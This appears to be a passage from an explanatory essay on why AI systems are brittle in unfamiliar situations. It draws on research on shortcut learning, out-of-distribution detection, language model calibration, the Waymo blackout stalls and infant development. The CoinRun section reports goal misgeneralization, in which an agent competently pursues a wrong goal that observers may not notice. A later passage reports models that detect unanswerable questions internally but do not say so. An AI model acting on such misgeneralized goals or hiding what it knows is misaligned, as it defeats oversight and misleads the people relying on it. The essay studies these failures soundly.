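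The other four output units have learned to copy their digits. This doesn't help the last one, because its learning rule contains only its own target and output. Marcus called this training independence. Adding layers doesn't remove the problem, because the weights leading out of the last input digit still never change, and the last output unit still learns only from its own targets, which are all 0.

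Marcus pointed out that the network's answer is a reasonable conclusion from its data, in which the last digit was always 0. "Copy every digit" and "copy the others and write 0 at the end" fit the even numbers equally well, just as shape and background fitted the photographs. People choose the first rule because they assume that all the columns work the same way, an assumption the network lacked.

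### Replies from connectionists

Connectionists, who model thought with neural networks, disagreed about how much this mattered. Elman argued in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* that the failure was appropriate. He compared it to an experiment in which a cat raised without seeing horizontal stripes failed to develop brain cells that respond to horizontal edges. A network whose last input has always been 0 is similarly deprived, whereas people bring a lifetime of experience to the task.

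This objection to the basic experiment is fair, but it doesn't explain the result of another experiment Marcus had run. He first trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then trained it to reverse the digits using only even numbers. The network still failed to reverse odd numbers, even though it had seen plenty of numbers ending in 1 while learning to copy.

Elman also showed that networks can fill some gaps in their training. He trained one to predict the next word in simple sentences, in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. Early in training, the network did not predict "boy" after "the girl talks to", but after 10,000 trials it did. Because "boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as other words for people, the network had learned to represent them similarly. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, replied that copying is a different problem.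 Many words can follow "talks to", so the network only has to put "boy" in a class it has already learned. In copying, each new input requires its own new output. Elman's result shows that similarity can support a good deal of generalization, but it doesn't show that a network of this kind can learn to copy a digit it has never had to produce.

In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) reran the five-digit version of the copying problem and solved it by changing the network. An ordinary network's average squared error was close to zero on even numbers and 0.99 on odd ones. Four different modifications brought the error on odd numbers below 0.0001. One represented the digit 0 as 1 and the digit 1 as 0, so that the last input was always active in training and its weights could change. Mitchell and colleagues called this a hack that works only for this problem.

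A more general solution was convolution, in which a network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so whatever it learns from the first four digits also applies to the fifth. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, compared the two designs over 100 training runs. The ordinary network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, and the convolutional one copied all of them. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) makes the related point that a learner's ability to judge whether two new items are identical depends on how it receives the inputs and how it is trained.

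These results show that some neural networks can solve such problems. They don't contradict Marcus, who limited his claim to networks that train each weight independently, which convolutional networks don't do. But the convolutional network succeeded because its designers already knew that all positions should work alike. Geirhos and colleagues note that the same design would have prevented their network from sorting stars and moons by position. It would not help with the cow on the beach, where the misleading feature is not a position.

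Mitchell and colleagues also argued that the problem is much more common than the artificial task suggests. Training examples usually vary in only some of the ways that new cases can, and the examples alone do not determine how a system should respond to the other kinds of variation. Its response must also depend on some assumption, which may come from the designers, the learning method or experience with other tasks.

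### A Breakout player and a raised paddle

The same problem affects systems that act. In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning method, on 200,000 frames of a standard version. They tested it on altered versions without further training. One A3C player received only the image, and another also received labels showing which pixels belonged to the ball, bricks, walls and paddle.

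They compared both with their own system, the Schema Network. It learns rules of cause and effect about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and uses them to plan its moves. The average scores per game were:

| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C with labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
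| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The raised paddle is the most striking case, because a person would hardly notice the change. A3C learns which moves tend to earn points for a given screen. If the paddle is always at the same height, A3C can learn when to move left or right without representing that the ball bounces off the paddle. The Schema Network learns rules about collisions, which still apply when the paddle is higher.

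Another test measured what the players had learned about rewards. Bricks of most colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one, and the colours were mixed at random in training. In the test, all the bricks that lost points were on one side. The Schema Network tended to aim for the other side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference, and its two versions averaged −3.8 and 1.6.

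The experiment is weaker evidence of brittleness than it looks. Kansky and colleagues gave no A3C score for the standard game, so readers can't tell how much the changes lowered its performance. A3C's training was also short, and its scores varied widely, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 20. Some of its failures may have come from poor training rather than from the new layouts. The Schema Network also had the advantage of a ready-made list of objects, although one of the A3C players got similar information from the labels and still did much worse.

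### The agent that ran past the coin

The Breakout players appear to have played badly in the altered games, but a system can also fail while still playing well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied this in CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot just memorize a sequence of moves, but in training the coin was always at the far right.

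Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had been rewarded only for getting the coin, but it behaved as if its goal were to move right, which had always led to the coin during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, since *CoinRun* (2023) trained similar agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, a thousand times the number of Breakout frames A3C trained on.

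The coin had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Similarly, the network in the cow example gave shape a small weight. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which is relevant to the case for wider training.

Either moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level could explain this behaviour. To find out which goal the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change its estimates. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same training.

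Langosco and colleagues distinguish a failure of capability generalization, in which an agent no longer does anything sensible, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. Their formal test compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, with how probable it would be under a policy that wasn't directed at any goal. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable on the assumption that it has a goal, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

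In a small grid world, one simulated agent reliably went to where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of at least 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another agent had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started somewhere else, and its probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for now the definition is more useful for clarifying the distinction than for checking real systems.

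An agent that has lost its skill can cause accidents, but the failure is usually easy to see. One that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal can overcome obstacles to reach a result nobody wanted, and an observer who checks only whether it moves competently won't notice the problem. Langosco and colleagues argue that this makes goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, especially in very capable systems.

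It isn't always obvious that the agent is at fault. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training didn't distinguish between the two. A person might do no better. Most people would guess that the coin was the point of the game in CoinRun, but their guess would come from having seen coins in other games.

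### Shortcuts in current models

Marcus thinks his 1998 result explains the weaknesses of much later systems. *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* argues that machine learning is still "lousy at outliers", meaning cases far from the training examples. Marcus cites an analysis of a driverless-car crash involving an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, explained that the system had not trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer, whereas a person would have seen at once that something big was in the road. Marcus predicted that the AI industry would collapse because of this weakness.

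That has not happened, and the 1998 argument does not apply to language models as directly as the essay suggests. These models use most of their weights at every position in a text, so what they learn at one position can transfer to others. Their training data also leave far fewer gaps than a list of even numbers. The argument from weight updates proves that a certain kind of network must fail on certain kinds of input, but it can't establish how often a large model with different architecture and training will fail on unusual questions.

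Shortcuts were common in earlier language models. Geirhos and colleagues describe a test in which BERT, a widely used model of the time, had to choose the correct line of argument. Looking only for the word "not" was enough to do better than chance. When researchers removed such cues from the dataset, BERT's performance dropped to chance, which suggests that it had learned little about the arguments themselves.

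The results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that current models rely much less on shortcuts but still use some. Altered puzzles and false premises accounted for only 8% of the wrong answers. If that share also holds for the five best models, about one in 400 of their answers was an error of this kind.

That figure probably understates the problem, because most of the questions were not altered puzzles. A test would have to consist of altered puzzles, each paired with its familiar original, to measure how often an alteration misleads a model. The exam's variants don't change a puzzle's logic, so a model that relies on the puzzle's general wording could answer a whole family of variants correctly and still give the old answer when a changed detail calls for a new one.

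## What getting oriented involves, and the argument that AI cannot do it

A shortcut does less harm to someone who notices when it stops working. A guest making coffee in a friend's kitchen may open the cupboard to the left of the sink because she keeps her cups there at home. If she finds saucepans instead, she looks elsewhere. A system that used the same shortcut but couldn't detect the mistake would take a saucepan and treat it as a cup.

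Getting oriented consists of noticing that a situation is new, deciding what the relevant objects are, finding out what one's actions do, inferring the goal, and checking one's understanding.

Suppose the guest has only used gas cookers, and her friend has an induction hob. She notices something is new when she sees a sheet of black glass without knobs or burners. She decides that the circles on the glass are probably the burners and the small symbols are switches, and that the pattern on the tiles doesn't matter. When she touches a symbol, a light comes on, but her aluminium pot stays cold. A steel pot heats up, so she guesses the hob needs magnetic pots. To check, she takes a magnet off the fridge, finds another pot it sticks to, and predicts this one will heat up too.

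She knew her goal from the start, but people often have to infer theirs. An apprentice who walks into an unfamiliar workshop and finds four turned legs, a round seat and some glue may have to work out that his job is to finish a stool.

The parts don't come in a fixed order. The cold pot was a second sign that something was new, and it changed what the guest considered relevant, because until then she had no reason to care whether a pot was magnetic.

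A system can fail at one part and do well at others. The CoinRun agent handled the enemies and obstacles well but pursued the wrong goal. MYCIN did not notice that the cholera patient called for anything unusual. Noticing matters especially for safety, because a system that detects an unfamiliar situation can stop or ask for help even if it is bad at the other parts.

### A program that monitors itself

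Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), called brittleness arguably the most important problem in AI. They thought designers should build programs that note when something is wrong, assess what kind of problem it is, and guide a solution into place, rather than trying to anticipate every difficulty. They called this process the metacognitive loop, where metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

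One of their examples is a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for robot cars, that kept trying to drive through a fence its sensors had missed. The vehicle could have detected the problem without knowing anything about fences, just by expecting to move forward and comparing that expectation with what was happening.

The loop stores expectations as statements with times attached. Suppose a program is due to meet somebody for lunch at noon. Shortly after noon, it adds "I see her" to its beliefs, which contradicts the report from its cameras that she isn't there. The program looks up the contradiction in a list of known types of problem, finds "missed appointment", and tries the first remedy listed, phoning her. If nothing on the list matches, it falls back on general responses, such as asking for help, trial and error, or giving up. The program also tracks how long this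 takes and treats a long enough lack of progress as a new problem, so the loop should not get stuck trying to fix the original one.

Anderson and Perlis tested the idea on a reinforcement learner in a grid of 64 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. They abruptly changed the values of the rewards after the learner had taken 10,000 actions. Ordinary learners recovered less well from bigger changes. A simple monitor tracked the average reward, the time between rewards and the reward in each square, and made the learner start from scratch after three violated expectations. Learners with this monitor did better than ordinary ones when the change was large. A more selective monitor could also ignore a problem or temporarily increase exploration. It did best overall, although it was weaker after medium-sized changes.

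This shows that monitoring can help, but the test was easy in one respect, because only the rewards changed and the designers had told the monitor to watch them. The loop doesn't need a list of possible causes, but somebody has to choose the expectations, and a change that violates none of them goes undetected. MYCIN included no expectation about whether its patients would recover, so a loop of this kind would not have caught the cholera error.

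The group also added monitoring to programs that converse with people. In one test, a user said "Send the Boston train to New York", saw the wrong train leave, and said "No, send the Boston train to New York". The original program sent the same train again. The new version treated the repeated command as evidence that it had misunderstood which train the user meant, and chose another one. A later program, ALFRED, asked what "Metro" meant when it first encountered the word. After the user explained that it was another name for the Metroliner, ALFRED carried out the command. MYCIN could only reply "unrecognized response" to an unknown word.

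ALFRED could learn "Metro" because it already had the concept of a Metroliner. Anderson and Perlis imagined a harder case, in which a Mars rover classifies rocks with over 90% accuracy at a test site on Earth but labels nearly everything on Mars "unknown". With a metacognitive loop, it could test itself on rocks it knows, get them all right, and infer that its categories are at fault rather than its instruments. It could then sort the unknown rocks into new groups and ask scientists on Earth about them. Anderson and Perlis acknowledged that this was beyond the state of the art in 2005. The example also shows that detecting a problem is only part of solving it, since the rover would still need better categories.

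Recent work continues the approach but mostly monitors training. *AI Training Manager* (2026) and *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) both describe controllers that adjust a system's training when something goes wrong. This may make training more reliable, but it doesn't test whether the finished system can detect an unfamiliar situation.

### How neural networks flag unfamiliar inputs

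The grid learner could detect a change because it kept receiving rewards. Most systems in use get no such feedback, so they have to detect new situations from the input alone.

A simple method is to flag an input when the network's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigns to any category, falls below a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence measures the wrong thing. A network trained only on cats and dogs has to choose one of the two for any image, just as the skin-disease network had to choose a disease for a rusty Chevrolet. If an airplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats, the network may classify it as a dog with great confidence.

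Many networks even tend to become more confident as inputs get stranger, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A network of such units divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region every category's score follows a linear formula. If someone keeps scaling up an input, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Suppose that in that region the cat score is 2x and the dog score is x, where x is the size of the input. The network then gives "cat" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 73% when x is 1 and 99.995% when x is 10, even if the training data included no input of that size.

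*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra category that is mathematically guaranteed to receive most of the probability for inputs far from the training data. But a photograph's pixels have a maximum brightness, so unfamiliar photographs like the airplane usually aren't far enough away for the guarantee to help.

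Li and colleagues measured how often confidence fails to identify unfamiliar real images in 14 networks. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too. Confidence also produces false alarms, because it can be low for a familiar kind of photograph that shows several objects the network could name.

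Another method is to look at the network's representation, usually the numbers in its last layer before the scores, and measure how far a new input is from the training examples. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of numbers for the new input, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ records how much they vary and how they vary together. With a single number, D is (z − μ)² divided by the variance. A deviation of 2 gives a D of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 4, but 16 if it is 0.5. An input therefore counts as strange when it differs from the average in ways that the training examples rarely do.

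This works only if the representation captures how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. The result was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it represented them in much the same way, and a detector that used this representation could hardly separate them.

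The obvious repair is to add a category for "anything else" and give the network examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that category, since they look like cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice. A related method trains a network to be uncertain about a large set of unusual images. This improved detection of unfamiliar images on most tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar things under altered conditions. A network that treats everything unfamiliar as a reason to stop can fail at tasks it could otherwise complete.

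Detection has improved as networks have learned from broader data. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) applied the Mahalanobis distance to three sizes of an image network trained on a huge general collection. On two difficult tests, where unfamiliar images resembled familiar ones, the average AUROC was 0.71 for the smallest network, 0.80 for the middle one and 0.89 for the largest. Even the largest therefore ranked about one pair in nine in the wrong order.

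Li and colleagues had already granted that broad training helps, but found that it helps slowly on hard cases. Even with the largest network they tested, a detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC, because the representation didn't distinguish some of the unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A better distance measure could not remove that error. The two papers used different tests, so their numbers are hard to compare, but their results are compatible. The objection about airplanes is very strong against a network that has learned only cats and dogs. It is weaker against one that has had to learn thousands of distinctions, though no network has learned all of them.

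### Whether language models signal what they don't know

A language model can express doubt in words, so researchers can ask it how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 four-choice questions to 15 models, the newest from early 2026, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. A quarter of the questions could not be answered without special access, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

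They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% every time would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Five of the models did worse. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer's 0.105.

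The comparison favors the models because the Brier score also rewards knowing more answers. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by the same method. Varying the stated confidence from question to question therefore helped the volunteer much more than Gemini. However, the volunteer was only one person, with internet access and a minute per question.

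Models are less reliable when a question presupposes something false. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Six small open models treated an invented term as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The models that most often declined to explain invented names also tended to decline more often for real ones, so some of their success came from general caution.

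Training models to reason does not necessarily help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that it made them 24% worse on average at declining questions that had no definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It found that reasoning models represented internally whether a problem was solvable but often failed to express this in their answers. In terms of the metacognitive loop, these models could note the problem but often did not act on it.

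Developers can train for this directly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using about 3% of a language model's reinforcement learning to teach it to answer factual questions when it knows the answer and abstain when it doesn't. According to the report, the model learned to abstain selectively, but developers still have to balance confident errors against unhelpful abstentions.

Telling a model to be careful can make it cautious in the wrong cases. In an example from *TRAPSBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro received a prompt with extra guidance and had to name the colour on top of a tumbling die in a clip. It answered "I don't know" when the clip contained the answer, and confidently answered "blue" when it didn't.

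### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at junctions, sometimes blocking buses and emergency vehicles. The company's account suggests that the cars did not stall simply because they failed to recognize an unfamiliar situation.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, however, a car asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it can go. The car then waits for a reply, according to Waymo's filing to the California regulator (2026). This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stayed where they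 were. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The filing lists 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026 that the company had about 70 remote assistants. Even if all of them had been working on San Francisco that evening, each would have had about 12 cars to look after.

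*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo blocked its way, and an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

Most parts of getting oriented seem to have worked. The cars usually detected that the lights were off, had a suitable rule for crossing, and still had the right destination. Checking failed because a car that requested confirmation depended on a person and had no good alternative when that person didn't answer. When ALFRED, the program that asked about the Metro, got no answer, it repeated the question, then asked whether everything was all right, and finally stopped expecting a reply. A car can't safely cross a junction just because nobody has answered, but it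 could perhaps pull over sooner.

The system also failed to notice the wider pattern. One dark traffic light is probably a local fault, but dozens mean a blackout, and a human driver who had passed five would be unlikely to ask for advice about the sixth. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that the jams may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is probably right that better management could have prevented most of the trouble, but the system's design also includes when a car should ask for help and what it should do while it waits.

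Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to contact an assistant at a dark light, according to its product manager in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). An internal alert now also goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they resemble the extra rules that programmers wrote for expert systems, because they cover an event that engineers now know about. An alert for any sudden rise in requests, whatever the reason, would be closer to what Anderson and Perlis had in mind.

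### The argument that AI will stay brittle

Waymo's cars already had a description that fitted the situation, since a dark traffic light works like a four-way stop. The guest in the kitchen had to come up with a new description when she sorted pots by whether a magnet would stick to them. According to one influential argument, the ability to form new descriptions is the most important part of getting oriented, and AI will remain brittle without it.

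Its best-known supporters are Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and his former student Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (a different Mitchell from the one who reran the digit-copying experiment). In the 1980s they built Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters, because they believed understanding analogy was crucial to humanlike AI.

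Mitchell calls the obstacle the "barrier of meaning", a phrase she took from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. In a 2021 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she argued that AI systems are brittle because they don't understand their data in any humanlike sense. Understanding a situation, in her view, largely means mapping it onto another that one already understands. She said that a network that has seen millions of photographs of bridges can probably recognize a new bridge over a river, but can't extend that concept to bridging the gender gap.

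Mitchell didn't present her view as a formal argument, but together with the points about representation that McCarthy, Anderson and Perlis made, it amounts to four premises:

1. A system whose representations are fixed by its makers or its data can describe only situations like the ones they had in mind or the ones in the data.
2. A new situation often needs a new description.
3. People build new descriptions by analogy and by combining simple concepts into complex ones.
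4. Wider training or more stored knowledge cannot replace this ability.

The conclusion is that AI will stay brittle until it builds its representations in the same way. This leaves open the possibility that machines could do so, and Mitchell has spent much of her career trying to make them.

MYCIN, which could not describe a death, and the network that represented dogs as if they were cats both support the first premise. But a fixed set of elements can produce an unlimited number of descriptions, just as 26 letters can spell words that nobody has written. A language model's vocabulary may be fixed only in this sense, which would not stop the model from producing new descriptions.

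The imaginary Mars rover illustrates the second premise, since its categories did not fit the rocks. But many real failures don't match that premise. Waymo's cars needed a better response to silence, not a new concept, and the CoinRun agent failed even though the coin was in plain view.

The guest's behaviour seems to fit the third premise, because she treated the circles on the glass as burners and combined "pot" with "magnetic". But she might have found a suitable pot by trial and error and thought of the explanation afterwards. Even if people rely on analogy and combination, a machine might get the same result in another way.

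The fourth premise matters most in practice because AI companies do use wider training. Mitchell argued that abstraction means learning from very few examples, so a system that needs thousands has already "lost the battle". Critics reply that training on enough different situations might teach a system to form new descriptions from a few examples, and so produce the ability rather than replace it. In 2021 Mitchell pointed out that none of the systems she had discussed could handle the ARC puzzles, which give only a few examples each. The best systems now can, so the premise depends on how they solve such puzzles and whether the ability carries over to other situations.

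## How people learn to get oriented, from simple situations to complex ones

Evidence from human psychology can test the third premise, that people build new descriptions by analogy and by combining simple concepts. The guest who worked out the induction hob had decades of experience with kitchens, and before that with cups, lights and solid objects. Some of the knowledge she used probably dated from her first months of life.

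### What infants assume

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke uses the term core knowledge for a small set of early-developing assumptions about objects, space, number and agents. Infants expect an object to move as a connected whole and to keep existing when hidden. They expect a person who reaches for a toy to want that toy. Psychologists infer this mainly from how long infants look. Infants tend to look longer when a ball seems to pass through a solid wall than when the wall stops it.

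With these assumptions, an infant can start to get oriented by dividing a scene into things that can move and be acted on. Spelke thinks the assumptions are largely innate, while others point out that infants are very good at picking up statistical regularities and may instead learn the assumptions early.

In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 31 months. They used a general learning method with no strong built-in assumptions. After training, the networks could fill in missing parts of a video and learn to recognize actions from a few labelled examples. This suggests that experience alone can teach some of what a child knows about how scenes change. The study can't show what infants start with, because the recordings began at six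 months and the child already had some idea of where to look.

### A video game with the clues removed

Adults still depend heavily on assumptions of this kind. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, asked people to play an unfamiliar game as quickly as possible, without telling them its goal. The player had to fetch a key and take it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers also made versions that hid or changed various clues but kept the same layout, reward and shortest route. A fresh group of 120 people played each version, with these average results:

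| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
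| Decoy blocks hide the plain blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All clues about objects, their meaning, their use and their similarity are hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, so people had evidently inferred the goal from the pictures. The decoys hurt performance more because players no longer knew which places were worth exploring. When no two ladders looked alike, learning how one worked didn't help players use the next.

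With all these clues hidden, players moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average therefore probably understates the difficulty.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent that got extra reward for exploring, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could be climbed made no significant difference to the agent, which started with no assumptions about these things. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its convolutional network had a built-in assumption about similarity.

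If robustness means only that performance stays the same after a change, the agent was more robust than the people, though it was a far worse player. In a simple game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with meaningless textures. The agent needed about 4 million with either. Even 20 minutes of human play on the larger game, at the same rate, is only about 60,000 key presses.

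Even the hardest version in the table left people some advantages, because things still fell downwards and the left arrow still moved the figure left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they had great difficulty finishing the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Much of people's ability to get oriented in a new game therefore seems to come from what is already familiar to them.

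The same knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, all 30 players walked their robot straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Like the networks that relied on backgrounds, the players used a shortcut, though theirs works in most games.

Dubey and colleagues noticed that the assumptions players most needed are roughly the ones infants acquire first. Infants have a basic notion of objects by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognize individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. The match is suggestive, but it rests on a few kinds of clue in one game, and how much players struggled without a clue depended partly on how thoroughly the researchers had hidden it.

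### What babies see, and in what order

Infants also meet the world in a particular order. *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which babies wore small head cameras at home. A curriculum is an order of learning, usually from simple cases to complex ones. Nobody plans the infant's curriculum, which comes about because what a baby sees depends on what her body can do.

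A baby under three months old can't go anywhere, so she sees what adults put in front of her, which is often their own faces. The cameras recorded about 15 minutes of faces per hour at that age and only 6 at one year. After the first birthday, other people's hands are commonly in view instead, and in 80% of cases they are handling an object.

At first, babies mostly see the same few faces and objects. Two or three people account for more than 80% of the images with faces that very young infants see. At mealtimes, babies aged eight to ten months nearly always have a few objects in view, such as spoons, bottles and bowls, and rarely see most others. Children usually learn the names of the common objects first. Smith and colleagues suggest that the repetition helps a baby pick out the right object in a cluttered scene when she hears its name.

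Very young babies also look at simpler scenes than adults do. *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* (Anderson, Candy and colleagues, 2024) compared 25,000 images from cameras worn by infants aged 3 to 13 weeks with 25,000 from cameras worn by adults. Scenes with few edges, running in few directions, made up 73% of the infants' images and 52% of the adults'. Many of the simplest and clearest infant images showed windows, doors, walls or light fittings.

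Babies born with cataracts provide some evidence that early experience matters. Even those whose cataracts are removed at four to six months have permanent difficulty judging how the features of a face are arranged. Smith and colleagues calculate that a typical baby sees about 270 hours of faces, mostly close up, in her first three months. A baby treated later misses those hours and may never make up for them, because by then she has begun to look at other things.

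### Why poor eyesight may help

Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed a different explanation. Newborns have blurred vision that sharpens gradually, but children who gain their sight later start with much sharper vision. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* adds that these children's sensitivity to colour becomes normal within days of surgery. Blur hides small details, so a newborn's visual system may have to combine information from a larger area, as recognizing a face also requires. A child who starts with sharp vision can rely on details instead.

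The team tested this with a convolutional network and photographs of faces. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), the network did best when it trained on blurred images first and then sharp ones. It did poorly when the order was reversed, and worse with only sharp images. Blurred images made its units respond to larger areas of the picture, and these areas did not shrink when the images became sharp.

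The earlier calculation with cows and camels shows how such an effect can arise. The network computed a·s + b·g, where s was the shape signal and g the background signal, and ordinary training ended with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. Suppose instead that the network is first trained on pictures with the background hidden, so that g is 0. The update to b is multiplied by g, so b stays at 0 while a rises to 1. When the backgrounds return, every training picture already has the correct score, so there is no error to increase b. A cow on a beach then gets the correct score of 1.

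In the opposite order, the network first learns a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. Hiding the background then raises a to 1 but leaves b at 0.3, so the cow on the beach scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is correct but barely above zero. Without any hidden backgrounds, the score was −0.8. Vogelsang and colleagues found the same ranking. But if the two kinds of picture are mixed, only a = 1 and b = 0 fit them all, so long enough training reaches those values without any special order.

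Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, applied the idea to ordinary object recognition. They gradually increased the sharpness, contrast and colour of the training images to imitate human vision from birth to age 25. They then tested the networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an airplane with elephant skin. Adults go by shape about 96% of the time, compared with 34% for an ordinary network and 70% for one trained on the developmental sequence. The developmental training also made the network slightly more accurate on normal photographs. A stronger version reached 83% but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy.

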